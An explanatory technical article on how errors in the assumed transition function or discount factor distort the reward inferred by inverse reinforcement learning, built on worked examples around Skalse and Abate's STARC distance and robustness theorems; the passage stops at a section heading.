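# Inverse reinforcement learning with a wrong model of the environment: how errors in the assumed dynamics or discount factor affect the inferred reward

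## What inverse reinforcement learning assumes about the environment

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is an area of machine learning concerned with inferring what an agent wants from what it does. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, a rule that scores each step an agent takes, and searches for behaviour with a high total score. IRL starts from observed behaviour and infers a reward function that would account for it. The agent might be a driver choosing a route, an animal looking for food, or an expert showing a robot how to do a job.

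An agent's behaviour alone does not reveal what it wants. Someone who carries an umbrella on a dry morning may be fond of umbrellas or may expect rain. To infer the reward from behaviour, an IRL algorithm (the learner) needs a model of what the agent's actions lead to and a discount factor, which sets how much the agent values later rewards. Either can be wrong. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that, for most learners in use, even a slight error in either one can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward.

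### A courier and a lake

IRL usually models the agent's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $\tau$, a reward function $R(s,a,s')$, a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and a distribution over starting states. The transition function gives the probability of each next state $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

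Suppose a courier at a depot has a parcel for a customer across a lake. She can take the ferry, which costs 0.5 and reaches the customer eight times out of ten, but lands at a village the other two times because of bad weather. Or she can take the road, which is free and always leads to the village. From the village, any action takes her to the customer in one step. The customer pays 10 on delivery, and then the process ends.

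| From | Action | To | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depot | Ferry | Customer | 0.8 | 9.5 |
| Depot | Ferry | Village | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| Depot | Road | Village | 1 | 0 |
| Village | Either | Customer | 1 | 10 |
| Customer | Either | Customer | 1 | 0 |

A policy $\pi$ is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. The return of a journey is the sum of its rewards, each multiplied by $\gamma$ once for every step of delay: $\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$. The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the return the agent can expect from state $s$ if she follows $\pi$, and the Q-function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is what she can expect if she first takes action $a$ and follows $\pi$ afterwards. An optimal policy takes only actions with the highest possible Q-value, and the optimal Q-function $Q^*$ satisfies the Bellman equation

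$$Q^*(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\tau(s,a)}\Big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')\Big].$$

Let $\gamma$ be 0.9. At the village the courier is one step from a payment of 10, so the village is worth 10. Taking the road is worth $0+0.9\times10=9.0$. Taking the ferry is worth slightly more, $0.8\times9.5+0.2\times(-0.5+0.9\times10)=9.3$.

A small change in the discount factor or the ferry's reliability would make the road the better choice. With $\gamma=0.95$, the road is worth 9.5 and the ferry 9.4, because a patient courier minds the extra step less. With $\gamma$ back at 0.9 and a ferry that gets through only four times in ten, the road is worth 9.0 and the ferry 8.9. An observer sees only the courier's choice, which depends on $R$, $\tau$ and $\gamma$ together.

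An MDP ranks all policies by their expected return $J(\pi)$ from the starting state, and this ranking is called the policy order. Here a policy that takes the ferry with probability $q$ earns $9.0+0.3q$, so policies with higher $q$ rank higher. The policy order contains more information than the identity of the best policy, and it is more useful to get right when nobody can compute the best policy exactly.

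The reward also depends on where the agent lands. Many papers write $R(s,a)$ and leave out $s'$, which loses nothing as long as $\tau$ stays fixed. For example, the ferry's immediate reward averages 7.5, and the courier's calculation comes out the same if 7.5 replaces the two rewards. But that average depends on the ferry getting through 80 per cent of the time. If it got through 40 per cent of the time, the same two rewards would average 3.5. Skalse and Abate keep $s'$ in the reward because they compare one reward function across several transition functions. They also assume finitely many states and actions, and that the agent can reach every state.

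### The inverse problem and its uses

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, posed the problem of recovering an MDP's reward function from optimal behaviour. They characterised the set of all rewards that make a given policy optimal. This set is large and always includes the reward that is zero everywhere, under which every policy is optimal. Their algorithms therefore use further criteria to choose one reward from the set, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains.

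IRL still has the two purposes Ng and Russell named. It can help a machine learn a skill from someone who has it, and it can help find out what reward a natural system is pursuing. When the aim is to copy a skill, the reward is a means to that end. Nobody knows how to write down a reward for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, so an engineer infers one from demonstrations and trains a robot on it. If the robot cleans the table well, it matters little whether the inferred reward matches what the demonstrator had in mind.

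When the aim is to learn preferences, the inferred reward has to match the real preferences. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys IRL alongside a branch of econometrics that developed separately and arrived at much the same mathematics. Economists in that field estimate preferences to predict behaviour under conditions not yet observed. One group estimated Danish car owners' preferences from data gathered under Denmark's very high tax on new cars, then computed how owners would respond to other tax rates. An estimate that only reproduced past purchases would not help predict those responses.

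Some projects combine these purposes. Rawat and Rust describe work on Google Maps that inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips, using a reward function with 360 million parameters, and improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. The project learned preferences but was judged by whether its recommendations improved. Skalse and Abate are mainly concerned with learning preferences, and their negative results matter much more for that purpose than for copying behaviour.

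### Models of the demonstrator

The learner needs an assumption, called a behavioural model, about how a reward function determines a policy. Most IRL algorithms use one of three behavioural models, all of which depend on $\tau$ and $\gamma$ through a Q-function.

The oldest behaviour model, optimality, assumes that the demonstrator takes only actions that maximise $Q^*(s,a)$. Both $\tau$ and $\gamma$ affect $Q^*$ through the Bellman equation above, where $\tau$ is the distribution over next states and $\gamma$ multiplies the value of what follows. Under this model, behaviour constrains the reward only weakly. If the courier always takes the ferry, and the learner knows everything about her reward except the fare, then any fare below 0.8 explains her behaviour equally well.

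People also make mistakes, and the Boltzmann-rational model allows for them. It supposes that

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp\big(\beta Q^*(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\big(\beta Q^*(s,a')\big)},$$

where $\beta>0$ sets how reliably the demonstrator picks the better action. $Q^*$ is the same function as before, so $\tau$ and $\gamma$ enter in the same two places. With $\beta=5$ the courier's advantage of 0.3 for the ferry makes her take it about 82 per cent of the time. The noise turns out to be useful to the learner, because the frequency of her mistakes reveals how much she stands to lose by them. A learner that knows $\beta$, $\tau$, $\gamma$ and the rest of her reward can read the fare off the 82 per cent, and gets exactly 0.5.

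The maximal causal entropy (MCE) model builds the randomness into the agent's objective. The demonstrator maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})+\alpha H(\pi(s_t))\big)\Big],$$

where $H$ is the Shannon entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the choice of action is, and $\alpha>0$ is its weight. The resulting policy again chooses actions in proportion to an exponential, this time $\exp(Q^S(s,a)/\alpha)$, with a "soft" Q-function in place of $Q^*$:

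$$Q^S(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\tau(s,a)}\Big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\alpha\log\sum_{a'}\exp\big(Q^S(s',a')/\alpha\big)\Big].$$

The maximum in the Bellman equation is now a smoothed maximum, with $\tau$ and $\gamma$ in the same places, so a state gains value from offering several good options. The courier with $\alpha=0.2$ still takes the ferry 82 per cent of the time, because the village and the jetty each leave her two equivalent actions and so carry the same bonus. But if one of the two lanes out of the village led back to the depot, the village would lose most of its bonus. The MCE courier would then take the ferry about 88 per cent of the time, while the Boltzmann-rational courier would stay at 82. An MCE agent can even favour an action that is not optimal. Skalse and Abate defend this as a rough picture of bounded rationality, since a traveller may prefer a direct train to a slightly faster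 route with connections because less can go wrong.

None of these models describes people accurately. Researchers can detect differences between human data and data generated from the standard models, and building a perfect model of human choice would mean solving much of psychology. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore separate the model $f$ that the learner assumes from the process $g$ that produced the behaviour. If $R^*$ is the true reward, the learner observes the policy $g(R^*)$ and infers a reward $R_H$ for which $f(R_H)=g(R^*)$. Any difference between $f$ and $g$ is misspecification. The learner is assumed to have unlimited data, so errors in this setting do not come from small samples.

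### Changes to a reward that leave the policy alone

Even with a perfect model, the learner generally cannot recover $R^*$ itself, because different rewards can produce the same policy. Skalse and Abate describe this ambiguity with three operations on rewards, and the courier example can illustrate each one.

Potential shaping adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward of every transition, where $\Phi$ is any function that assigns a number to each state. It moves reward forwards or backwards in time, at an exchange rate set by $\gamma$. Let $\Phi$ be 5 at the village and 0 elsewhere, with $\gamma=0.9$. Every arrival at the village then gains 4.5 and every departure from it loses 5:

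- road: $4.5+0.9\times5=9.0$, as before;
- ferry: $0.8\times9.5+0.2\times(4.0+0.9\times5)=9.3$, as before.

Shaping lowers the Q-value of every action in state $s$ by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, so the differences between the actions' Q-values stay the same. Adding a constant to all rewards is a special case of shaping. For example, when $\gamma$ is 0.9, a potential of −10 everywhere adds 1 to each reward.

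S'-redistribution changes the rewards of the possible next states of an action while keeping their expected value under $\tau$. Take 1 away from the ferry's reward for reaching the customer and add 4 to its reward for landing at the village:

- before: $0.8\times9.5+0.2\times(-0.5)=7.5$;
- after: $0.8\times8.5+0.2\times3.5=7.5$.

The courier now gets extra reward in bad weather, but her Q-values stay the same. Redistribution can also change the reward of an impossible transition arbitrarily. For example, a bonus of a million for reaching the customer directly by road would have no effect, because the road never leads directly there.

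Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number. Doubling the courier's rewards gives:

- ferry $18.6$, road $18.0$, so the ferry still wins;
- a gap of $0.6$ instead of $0.3$, so with $\beta=5$ she takes the ferry 95 per cent of the time instead of 82.

Scaling the reward keeps the ranking of policies but changes the behaviour of a noisy agent. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards produce the same Boltzmann-rational policy exactly when they differ by potential shaping and S'-redistribution, and that the same holds for the MCE policy. They also prove that two rewards have the same policy order exactly when they differ by some combination of potential shaping, S'-redistribution and positive scaling. Any other change to the reward would therefore be detectable from the policy in the first case, and would alter the policy order in the second.

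Together, the two results imply that if the learner's model is correct, every reward that fits the demonstrations ranks policies in the same order as the true reward, so it does not matter which one the algorithm returns. A wrong value of $\beta$ or $\alpha$ does not change this order either, because the learner compensates by scaling the reward. Under the optimality model, by contrast, the demonstrations identify the optimal policies, but the rewards that fit can rank the other policies differently, except when there is only one state and two actions.

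Shaping is guaranteed to preserve the policy only for a particular $\gamma$, and redistribution only for a particular $\tau$, though the last few paragraphs left out these subscripts. Each adds an invisible component to the reward, meaning one that does not affect the policy, and this component can be any size. For example, the consolation prize for bad weather could be 4 or 4,000, as long as the reward for reaching the customer falls to match. Under a different $\tau$ or $\gamma$, the same component may change the policy.

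### Assumed, true and evaluation values

Keeping track of this takes three copies of each quantity. Write $\tau_A$ and $\gamma_A$ for the values the learner assumes, $\tau_T$ and $\gamma_T$ for those under which the demonstrations were produced, and $\tau_E$ and $\gamma_E$ for those under which someone judges or uses the inferred reward. If the behavioural model is right in every other respect, the learner ends up with a reward $R_H$ that satisfies

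$$f_{\tau_A,\gamma_A}(R_H)=f_{\tau_T,\gamma_T}(R^*),$$

and the question is how well $R_H$ and $R^*$ agree about policies under $\tau_E$ and $\gamma_E$. (The starting distribution needs no such treatment. If two rewards have the same policy order for one starting distribution, they have it for all of them.)

This notation covers three situations that are easy to confuse. The table gives the ferry's chance of reaching the customer in each.

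| Setting | $\tau_A$ | $\tau_T$ | $\tau_E$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The learner has the world wrong | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| The demonstrator has the world wrong | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| The world changes afterwards | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The courier knows how reliable the ferry is, but the learner's model wrongly assumes that it usually misses the jetty. She takes the ferry 82 per cent of the time. If the fare is the only part of her reward that the algorithm can adjust, it fits this behaviour by inferring a fare of 0.1 instead of 0.5. Assuming $\gamma_A=0.95$ when her discount factor is 0.9 also gives a fare of 0.1. In both cases the error in the reward offsets the error in the model, so the learner reproduces her behaviour perfectly. This is enough if the goal is only to imitate her at that depot.

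The second row covers false beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe both of the traditions they survey as assuming that people maximise expected reward given their beliefs about what their actions lead to, which can be mistaken. A courier who believes the ferry gets through with probability 0.4, when the correct figure is 0.8, will take it only about 38 per cent of the time. A learner that uses the correct figure then infers a fare of 0.9 and overestimates how expensive she finds the ferry. Here $\tau_T$ describes the world as she believes it to be, because her policy came from those beliefs, so the learner would be wrong to assume an accurate physical model. The equation for $R_H$ has the same form as in the first row, but the yardstick $\tau_E$ now agrees with the learner's model and disagrees with the demonstrator's.

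In the last row, the learner's model was right, and the learner inferred a reward that ranked the policies correctly for the ferry as it was. But suppose that, of all the rewards that fitted, it chose the one with the consolation prize. If the ferry then starts getting through only four times in ten, the courier's true reward favours the road by 0.1, while the inferred reward favours the ferry by 1.9. This is the problem of transfer, and a version of it arises whenever the Danish tax study is used to predict behaviour under a new tax.

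The first and last rows apply to the discount factor. An analyst may guess a commuter's $\gamma$ wrongly, or may infer the commuter's preferences correctly and then want to plan with more patience than the commuter has, so that $\gamma_E$ differs from $\gamma_T$. The middle row doesn't really apply, because how much someone cares about later reward is part of what they want rather than a belief that could be false. A good deal of behavioural research also suggests that people discount hyperbolically, with a rate that falls as the delay grows. For such a person, no value of $\gamma_T$ is correct. Even when an artificial agent discounts at a constant rate, researchers tend to choose the value of $\gamma$ somewhat arbitrarily, and as Skalse and Abate point out in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023), it can be hard to establish afterwards which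 value they used.

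## How the error in an inferred reward is measured

The distance between an inferred reward $R_H$ and the true reward $R^*$ can be defined in different ways. For someone who wants to act on another agent's preferences, the distance should be small when optimising $R_H$ instead of $R^*$ does little damage, and large when it could do a lot.

### Why ordinary distance fails

A reward function over finitely many states and actions is a list of numbers, one for each combination of state, action and next state. The courier's reward has $3\times2\times3=18$ entries. With impossible transitions set to zero, four entries are non-zero: 9.5 and −0.5 for the ferry, and 10 for each of the two lanes out of the village. The obvious measure of the difference between two rewards is the Euclidean, or $\ell^2$, distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their entries. The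 courier's reward $R$ has length 17.0, which is its distance from the reward that is zero everywhere.

- $R$ and $100R$ rank all policies identically, and they lie 1,687 apart.
- $0.001R$ and $-0.001R$ rank all policies in opposite orders, and they lie 0.034 apart.

The $\ell^2$ distance between two rewards can also be large because of components that have no effect on behaviour. For example, a suitably offset consolation prize of 4,000 for bad weather leaves the courier's behaviour unchanged but moves her reward by more than 4,000. Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan measure error this way in an earlier analysis of misspecification, and Skalse and Abate object to it on these grounds.

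### The STARC distance

Skalse, Abate and four colleagues proposed a replacement in 2023, the STARC distance (for "standardised reward comparison"). It first swaps each reward for a standard representative, chosen so that rewards with the same policy order share one, and only then measures distance. For a given transition function and discount factor, let $V(R)$ be the set of all rewards that differ from $R$ by potential shaping and S'-redistribution. Then

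$$c(R)=\text{the shortest reward in }V(R),\qquad s(R)=\frac{c(R)}{\lVert c(R)\rVert_2},\qquad d(R_1,R_2)=\tfrac12\,\lVert s(R_1)-s(R_2)\rVert_2,$$

where "shortest" refers to $\ell^2$ length. If $c(R)$ is zero there is nothing to divide by, and $s(R)$ is zero too.

The shortest reward exists and is unique because $V(R)$ is flat, like a plane in space, and a plane has one point nearest the origin. For the ferry alone, redistribution allows any pair of rewards that averages 7.5 over the two landings. The shortest such pair is 8.82 for the customer and 2.21 for the village, in proportion to their probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Shaping then allows much more shrinkage. With $\gamma=0.9$ and a potential of 8.78 at the depot, 9.61 at the village and −0.49 at the customer, the courier's whole reward comes down to this:

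| Transition | Original reward | Shortest equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Ferry to customer | 9.5 | 0.109 |
| Ferry to village | −0.5 | 0.027 |
| Road to village | 0 | −0.136 |
| Village to customer, either lane | 10 | −0.049 |
| Staying at the customer, either action | 0 | 0.049 |

The ferry still beats the road by 0.3, but the length has fallen from 17.0 to 0.2. Almost all of the original reward did not affect which policy is better.

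Let $\eta^\pi$ be the vector of how often policy $\pi$ makes each transition, with later visits discounted. The policy's return is then $J(\pi)=\eta^\pi\cdot R$, so the difference in return between two policies is $(\eta^{\pi_1}-\eta^{\pi_2})\cdot R$. Shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount and redistribution changes none of them, so neither affects this difference. The shortest reward keeps only the part of $R$ that affects comparisons between policies.

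Dividing by the length removes the effect of positive scaling and leaves only a direction. Halving the final distance keeps it between 0 and 1. The distance is 0 exactly when the two rewards rank policies in the same order, and 1 exactly when they rank them in opposite orders.

The courier has only one real decision, so in her world the distance from her true reward can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. It is 0 for any fare below 0.8 and 1 for any fare above 0.8. At exactly 0.8 it is 0.5, because she is then indifferent between all policies. The learner that wrongly assumed the ferry was unreliable inferred a fare of 0.1, so its distance is 0, while the learner that observed a courier with false beliefs inferred 0.9, so its distance is 1.

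The distance also depends on the environment, so here it is computed with $\tau_E$ and $\gamma_E$. The reward with a consolation prize for bad weather is at distance 0 from the courier's true reward when the ferry gets through eight times in ten, and at distance 1 when it gets through only four times in ten.

### An example with three routes

Intermediate distances require an example with more options. Suppose a second courier makes a round trip from the depot every day by ferry, road or rail, and values the trips at 6, 3 and 0. There is one state and every action leads back to it, so redistribution changes nothing and shaping can only add a constant. The shortest equivalent reward is therefore the original minus its average.

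Say the learner infers 6, 0 and 3, which swaps road and rail:

- true reward: subtract 3 to get $(3,0,-3)$, then divide by $\sqrt{18}$ to get $(0.71,0,-0.71)$;
- inferred reward: subtract 3 to get $(3,-3,0)$, then divide by $\sqrt{18}$ to get $(0.71,-0.71,0)$;
- difference: $(0,0.71,-0.71)$, which has length 1, so the STARC distance is 0.5.

The table gives the distance for several inferred rewards. The last column gives the most true reward the courier can lose by switching to a policy that scores at least as high under the inferred reward. The loss is given as a share of the gap between her best and worst policies.

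| Inferred reward (ferry, road, rail) | Angle to the true reward | STARC distance | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 6, 0 | 0° | 0 | 0% |
| 6, 2, 0 | 11° | 0.09 | 17% |
| 6, 0, 3 | 60° | 0.50 | 75% |
| 3, 3, 3 | none | 0.50 | 100% |
| 0, 3, 0 | 90° | 0.71 | 100% |
| 0, 3, 6 | 180° | 1 | 100% |

The 75 per cent comes from comparing a coin toss between ferry and road with always going by rail. Both are worth 3 a trip under the inferred reward, but under the true reward the coin toss is worth 4.5 and rail is worth 0. Choosing rail therefore loses 4.5, which is three quarters of the gap of 6.

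Both Skalse and Abate in *Quantifying the Sensitivity* and Skalse and Abate in the longer *Partial Identifiability* describe a distance of 0.5 as the case of nearly orthogonal rewards. That does not follow from their definition, which is the same in both papers. Perpendicular vectors of length 1 lie $\sqrt2$ apart, and half of that is 0.71. In general, rewards at an angle $\theta$ have a distance of $\sin(\theta/2)$, so 0.5 corresponds to 60 degrees. A formula elsewhere in the longer paper agrees, since it converts a distance $\epsilon$ into the angle $2\arcsin\epsilon$. (The matching formula in the conference paper has $\epsilon/2$ in place of $\epsilon$, which leaves out the halving.)

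The slip weakens their conclusions only slightly. Any reward under which some policies are better than others is at distance 0.5 from a trivial reward, under which all policies are equally good. A learner that ignored the demonstrations and always returned a trivial reward would therefore never be more than 0.5 from the truth. The theorems on wrong transition functions and discount factors rule out any better guarantee.

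### Bounds on regret

The last column of the table is an example of worst-case regret, and the main argument for the STARC distance is that it bounds this quantity from both sides. Write $J^*$ for expected return under $R^*$ and $J_H$ for expected return under $R_H$. The upper bound, which Skalse and Abate call soundness, covers every pair of policies with $J_H(\pi_2)\ge J_H(\pi_1)$, that is, every change of policy that the inferred reward would approve:

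$$J^*(\pi_1)-J^*(\pi_2)\;\le\;U\cdot\big(\max_\pi J^*(\pi)-\min_\pi J^*(\pi)\big)\cdot d(R^*,R_H).$$

The left side is what the change costs by the true reward. $U$ is a positive constant that does not depend on the two rewards, so a small distance guarantees a small loss. The lower bound, completeness, states that some approved change of policy costs at least

$$L\cdot\big(\max_\pi J^*(\pi)-\min_\pi J^*(\pi)\big)\cdot d(R^*,R_H)$$

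for another positive constant $L$. Without it, a distance could raise false alarms by being large for rewards that are harmless to confuse.

Any two distances that satisfy both bounds agree up to constant factors. STARC is a family of distances, and Skalse and Abate list other ways to choose the representative and measure its length. The choice changes specific values such as 0.5, but not whether an error shrinks to zero.

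Soundness guarantees only that some $U$ exists for a given environment, so a distance of 0.1 does not translate into a fixed percentage of regret. $U$ must be at least 2, because a trivial inferred reward lies at a distance of 0.5 and permits the full loss. The bounds also cover every approved change of policy, not just a move to the best one. Under the inferred reward $(6,0,3)$, the second courier should take the ferry, as under the true reward, so a planner that finds the exact optimum loses nothing. But a planner that only improves on its current policy might do worse by switching from road to rail. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that this notion of regret is strong and that a weaker one might permit a more lenient distance.

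### Why not EPIC

Before STARC, the most widely used distance between rewards was EPIC (Equivalent Policy-Invariant Comparison), which Adam Gleave and colleagues proposed in 2021. EPIC does not depend on the transition function, so it can assign a nonzero distance to rewards that differ only by harmless S'-redistribution. Skalse and Abate point out that, starting from any reward, redistribution alone can produce pairs of rewards whose EPIC distance is arbitrarily close to 1. For example, the EPIC distance between the courier's reward with and without a large consolation prize can be large, though the prize does not change the value of any policy.

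Optimal, Boltzmann-rational and MCE policies are all unaffected by redistribution, so under EPIC a learner with a correct model could still return a reward at nearly the maximum distance from the true reward. Every model would therefore fail even without misspecification, which would make the analysis uninformative. EPIC also lacks both of the regret bounds above, although its inventors proved a weaker one.

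### The definition of ε-robustness

With a distance in hand, Skalse and Abate can define what it means for a learner to tolerate a wrong model. The learner's model $f$ is ε-robust to misspecification with the demonstrator's actual process $g$ if four conditions hold:

1. If $f(R_1)=g(R_2)$, then $d(R_1,R_2)\le\epsilon$. Here $R_2$ is the true reward and $R_1$ is any reward the learner might return after seeing the demonstrations. This is the core of the definition.
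2. If $f(R_1)=f(R_2)$, then $d(R_1,R_2)\le\epsilon$. The learner must also come within $\epsilon$ of the truth when its model is right.
3. $\mathrm{Im}(g)\subseteq\mathrm{Im}(f)$: every policy that $g$ can produce is one that $f$ can produce for some reward. Otherwise the learner could meet behaviour that its model rules out, and what it did next would depend on the details of the algorithm.
4. $f\neq g$. If the two are the same, there is no misspecification. This condition only keeps the terminology tidy.

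Condition 2 is the least obviously necessary. Suppose there are four rewards, where $R_1$ is close to $R_2$ and $R_3$ is close to $R_4$, but $R_2$ is far from $R_3$. The learner's model predicts the same policy for $R_2$ and $R_3$, so it cannot tell them apart. The real demonstrator follows one policy under $R_1$ and $R_2$, which the learner attributes to $R_1$, and another under $R_3$ and $R_4$, which the learner attributes to $R_4$. The inferred reward is then always close to the true one, but only because the demonstrator never follows the policy that the model predicts for both $R_2$ and $R_3$, and condition 2 excludes such cases.

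Condition 2 also rules out the optimality model when $\epsilon$ is small. The rewards $(6,3,0)$ and $(6,0,3)$ make the same policy optimal and lie 0.5 apart, so a learner that assumes optimality could confuse them even without misspecification.

Condition 3 may be stricter than necessary in practice. A learner that assumes Boltzmann-rational behavior gives every action a nonzero probability, so a demonstrator who never takes one of the actions violates the condition. Skalse and Abate expect most sensible algorithms to treat such an action as very rare.

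For the Boltzmann-rational and MCE models, an equivalent definition is that $f$ is ε-robust to $g$ exactly when, for every true reward, a demonstrator who follows $g$ behaves as $f$ would predict for some reward at most $\epsilon$ away from the true one. The courier with false beliefs behaves as a well-informed courier would if the fare were 0.9. That reward is at distance 1 from her real one, so the learner's model is not robust to her mistake.

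If $g$ gives the same policy for two rewards, a learner that is $\epsilon$-robust to $g$ must return an answer within $\epsilon$ of both. By the triangle inequality, the two rewards are then at most $2\epsilon$ apart. So if two rewards at distance 1 produce the same demonstrations under $g$, no learner can be $\epsilon$-robust to $g$ for any $\epsilon$ below 0.5.

### The 2023 definition

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) used an earlier version without distances. It sorts all rewards into classes and requires the inferred reward to be in the same class as the true one, with the other conditions unchanged. The paper sorts rewards either by which policies are optimal or by the full ranking of policies.

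Requiring the inferred reward to rank policies in the same order as the true reward is equivalent to ε-robustness with $\epsilon=0$ under the STARC distance. This requirement does not distinguish small errors from large ones. If the true reward is $(6,3,0)$, its exact reversal $(0,3,6)$ fails, but so does $(6,2,0)$.

Requiring the same optimal policies is weaker than requiring the same order, but a reward that meets this requirement can have a larger STARC distance than one that fails it. $(6,0,3)$ meets it when compared with $(6,3,0)$, although the distance is 0.5. If the second courier's true values are $(6,5.9,0)$ and the learner infers $(5.9,6,0)$, the optimal policy changes from ferry to road and the learner fails, although the distance is under 0.02 and the switch loses only 0.1 on a scale of 6.

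A failure under the 2023 definition therefore doesn't show whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the reward. The distance-based definition was designed to answer that question. The longer paper keeps both, partly because the class-based definition is easier to work with. For example, under the class-based definition a learner can never do better with a wrong model than with a correct one, whereas under the distance-based definition it can do better by up to a factor of two.

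### A worst-case standard

Both definitions set a condition on every pair of rewards, so a single bad pair makes a model fail, even if the learner would do well for most rewards. The learner that assumed the ferry was unreliable still ranked the policies correctly when it adjusted only the fare. Suppose instead that its inferred reward for reaching the customer by ferry is 3 lower and its reward for landing at the village is 2 higher. These changes cancel if four crossings in ten succeed, as the learner assumes, so its model still predicts that the courier takes the ferry 82 per cent of the time. With the real ferry, the altered reward favours the road by 1.3, and its distance from the true reward is 1. The demonstrations fit both inferred rewards equally well, so the learner fails the definition whichever one it returns.

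Skalse and Abate defend this standard for analysts who want to assume nothing about the true reward or about how the algorithm chooses between rewards that fit equally well. They also state the definition relative to a chosen set of candidate rewards, so an analyst with prior knowledge can exclude far-fetched ones.

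## The effect of a wrong transition function

An error of one percentage point in a single transition probability can reverse the inferred reward. Suppose an agent can accept or decline a gamble. Declining is worth 0, and accepting leads to one of two terminal states, $s_1$ or $s_2$. The learner's model gives each state a probability of 0.50, but the true probability of $s_1$ is 0.51.

Let the agent's true reward be 1 in both states, so the gamble is worth 1. If the agent is Boltzmann-rational with $\beta=1$, it accepts 73 per cent of the time. The learner works out from this, correctly, that the gamble is worth 1. It then has to split that value between two unknown numbers, the reward $X$ for reaching $s_1$ and the reward $Y$ for reaching $s_2$, and its model fixes only their average:

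$$0.5(X+Y)=1.$$

In the real world the gamble is worth

$$0.51X+0.49Y=0.5(X+Y)+0.01(X-Y)=1+0.01(X-Y),$$

and the demonstrations leave $X-Y$ completely open.

| $X$ | $Y$ | Worth in the learner's model | Worth in reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 51 | −49 | 1 | 2 |
| −49 | 51 | 1 | 0 |
| −149 | 151 | 1 | −2 |

All four rewards predict that the agent accepts 73 per cent of the time. Under the last one, the real gamble is a bad bet, so a planner using it would always decline. More demonstrations would not help, because the learner already knows the agent's policy exactly.

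Skalse and Abate give the general form of this example in *Quantifying the Sensitivity*. Suppose the action reaches $s_1$ with probability $p$ in one world and $q$ in another. If $p \neq q$, then for any value $m$ of the action in the first world and any value $x$ in the second, some pair of rewards, $X$ for reaching $s_1$ and $Y$ for not reaching it, produces both. The two values give two equations in $X$ and $Y$, and the solution has $X-Y=(x-m)/(q-p)$. In this example, that is $(-2-1)/0.01=-300$. The closer $p$ and $q$ are, the larger the rewards have to be.

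### The theorem

S'-redistribution with a transition function $\tau$ changes the rewards for an action's possible next states while keeping their average under $\tau$. Let $f_\tau$ be a behavioural model that uses $\tau$ and whose prediction never changes under S'-redistribution with $\tau$. If $\tau_A\neq\tau_T$, then $f_{\tau_A}$ is not $\epsilon$-robust to misspecification with $f_{\tau_T}$ for any $\epsilon<0.5$, whichever $\tau_E$ and $\gamma$ are used to compute the STARC distance.

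This is Theorem 5 in *Quantifying the Sensitivity* and Theorem 73 in the longer *Partial Identifiability*. The optimality, Boltzmann-rational and MCE models all meet its condition. The theorem sets no minimum size for the error, so it applies even if the learner has one probability wrong in the tenth decimal place, for one action in one state, and everything else right. A guarantee of 0.5 or worse is useless because a trivial reward already meets it.

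### The invisible component

The proof starts with a reward that is invisible in one world and matters in another. Take two transition functions $\tau$ and $\tau'$ that differ at some state-action pair $(s,a)$. Define a reward $R^\dagger$ that is zero on every transition except those that follow action $a$ in state $s$. Choose its values there so that

$$\sum_{s'}\tau(s'\mid s,a)\,R^\dagger(s,a,s')=0\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_{s'}\tau'(s'\mid s,a)\,R^\dagger(s,a,s')=1.$$

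These two equations could conflict only if one list of probabilities were a multiple of the other. Both lists sum to 1, so the multiple would have to be 1 and the lists would be identical, which they are not. A solution therefore always exists. If the action can lead to only two states, and reaches $s_1$ with probability $p$ under $\tau$ and $q$ under $\tau'$, one can write the solution down:

$$R^\dagger(s,a,s_1)=\frac{1-p}{q-p},\qquad R^\dagger(s,a,s_2)=\frac{-p}{q-p}.$$

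For the gamble, with $p=0.50$ and $q=0.51$, this gives 50 and −50. The misleading reward in the last row of the table is the true reward minus three times $R^\dagger$.

The formula also covers events that the learner's model rules out. If $p=0$ and $q=0.01$, then $R^\dagger$ is 100 for the landing that the model rules out and 0 for the other. The learner can assign any reward to a landing that has zero probability in its model, but this landing actually happens one time in a hundred.

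Adding any multiple of $R^\dagger$ to a reward is an S'-redistribution with $\tau$, because the average change is zero. So for every reward $R$ and every number $\alpha$,

$$f_\tau(R+\alpha R^\dagger)=f_\tau(R).$$

Under $\tau'$, however, $R^\dagger$ is not trivial. Since the agent can reach every state, some policy visits $s$. Changing that policy to always choose $a$ in $s$ gives a higher return under $R^\dagger$ than changing it to never choose $a$ there. The reward $-R^\dagger$ ranks policies in the opposite order, so the two rewards are at distance 1 from each other under $\tau'$, even though they produce the same behaviour under $\tau$.

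The rewards that average to zero under $\tau$ form a space with $|S||A|(|S|-1)$ dimensions. In the courier's world, where a reward has 18 entries, this space takes up 12 of the 18 dimensions. Potential shaping accounts for another 3, so behaviour can reveal only the remaining 3.

### When the learner has the world wrong

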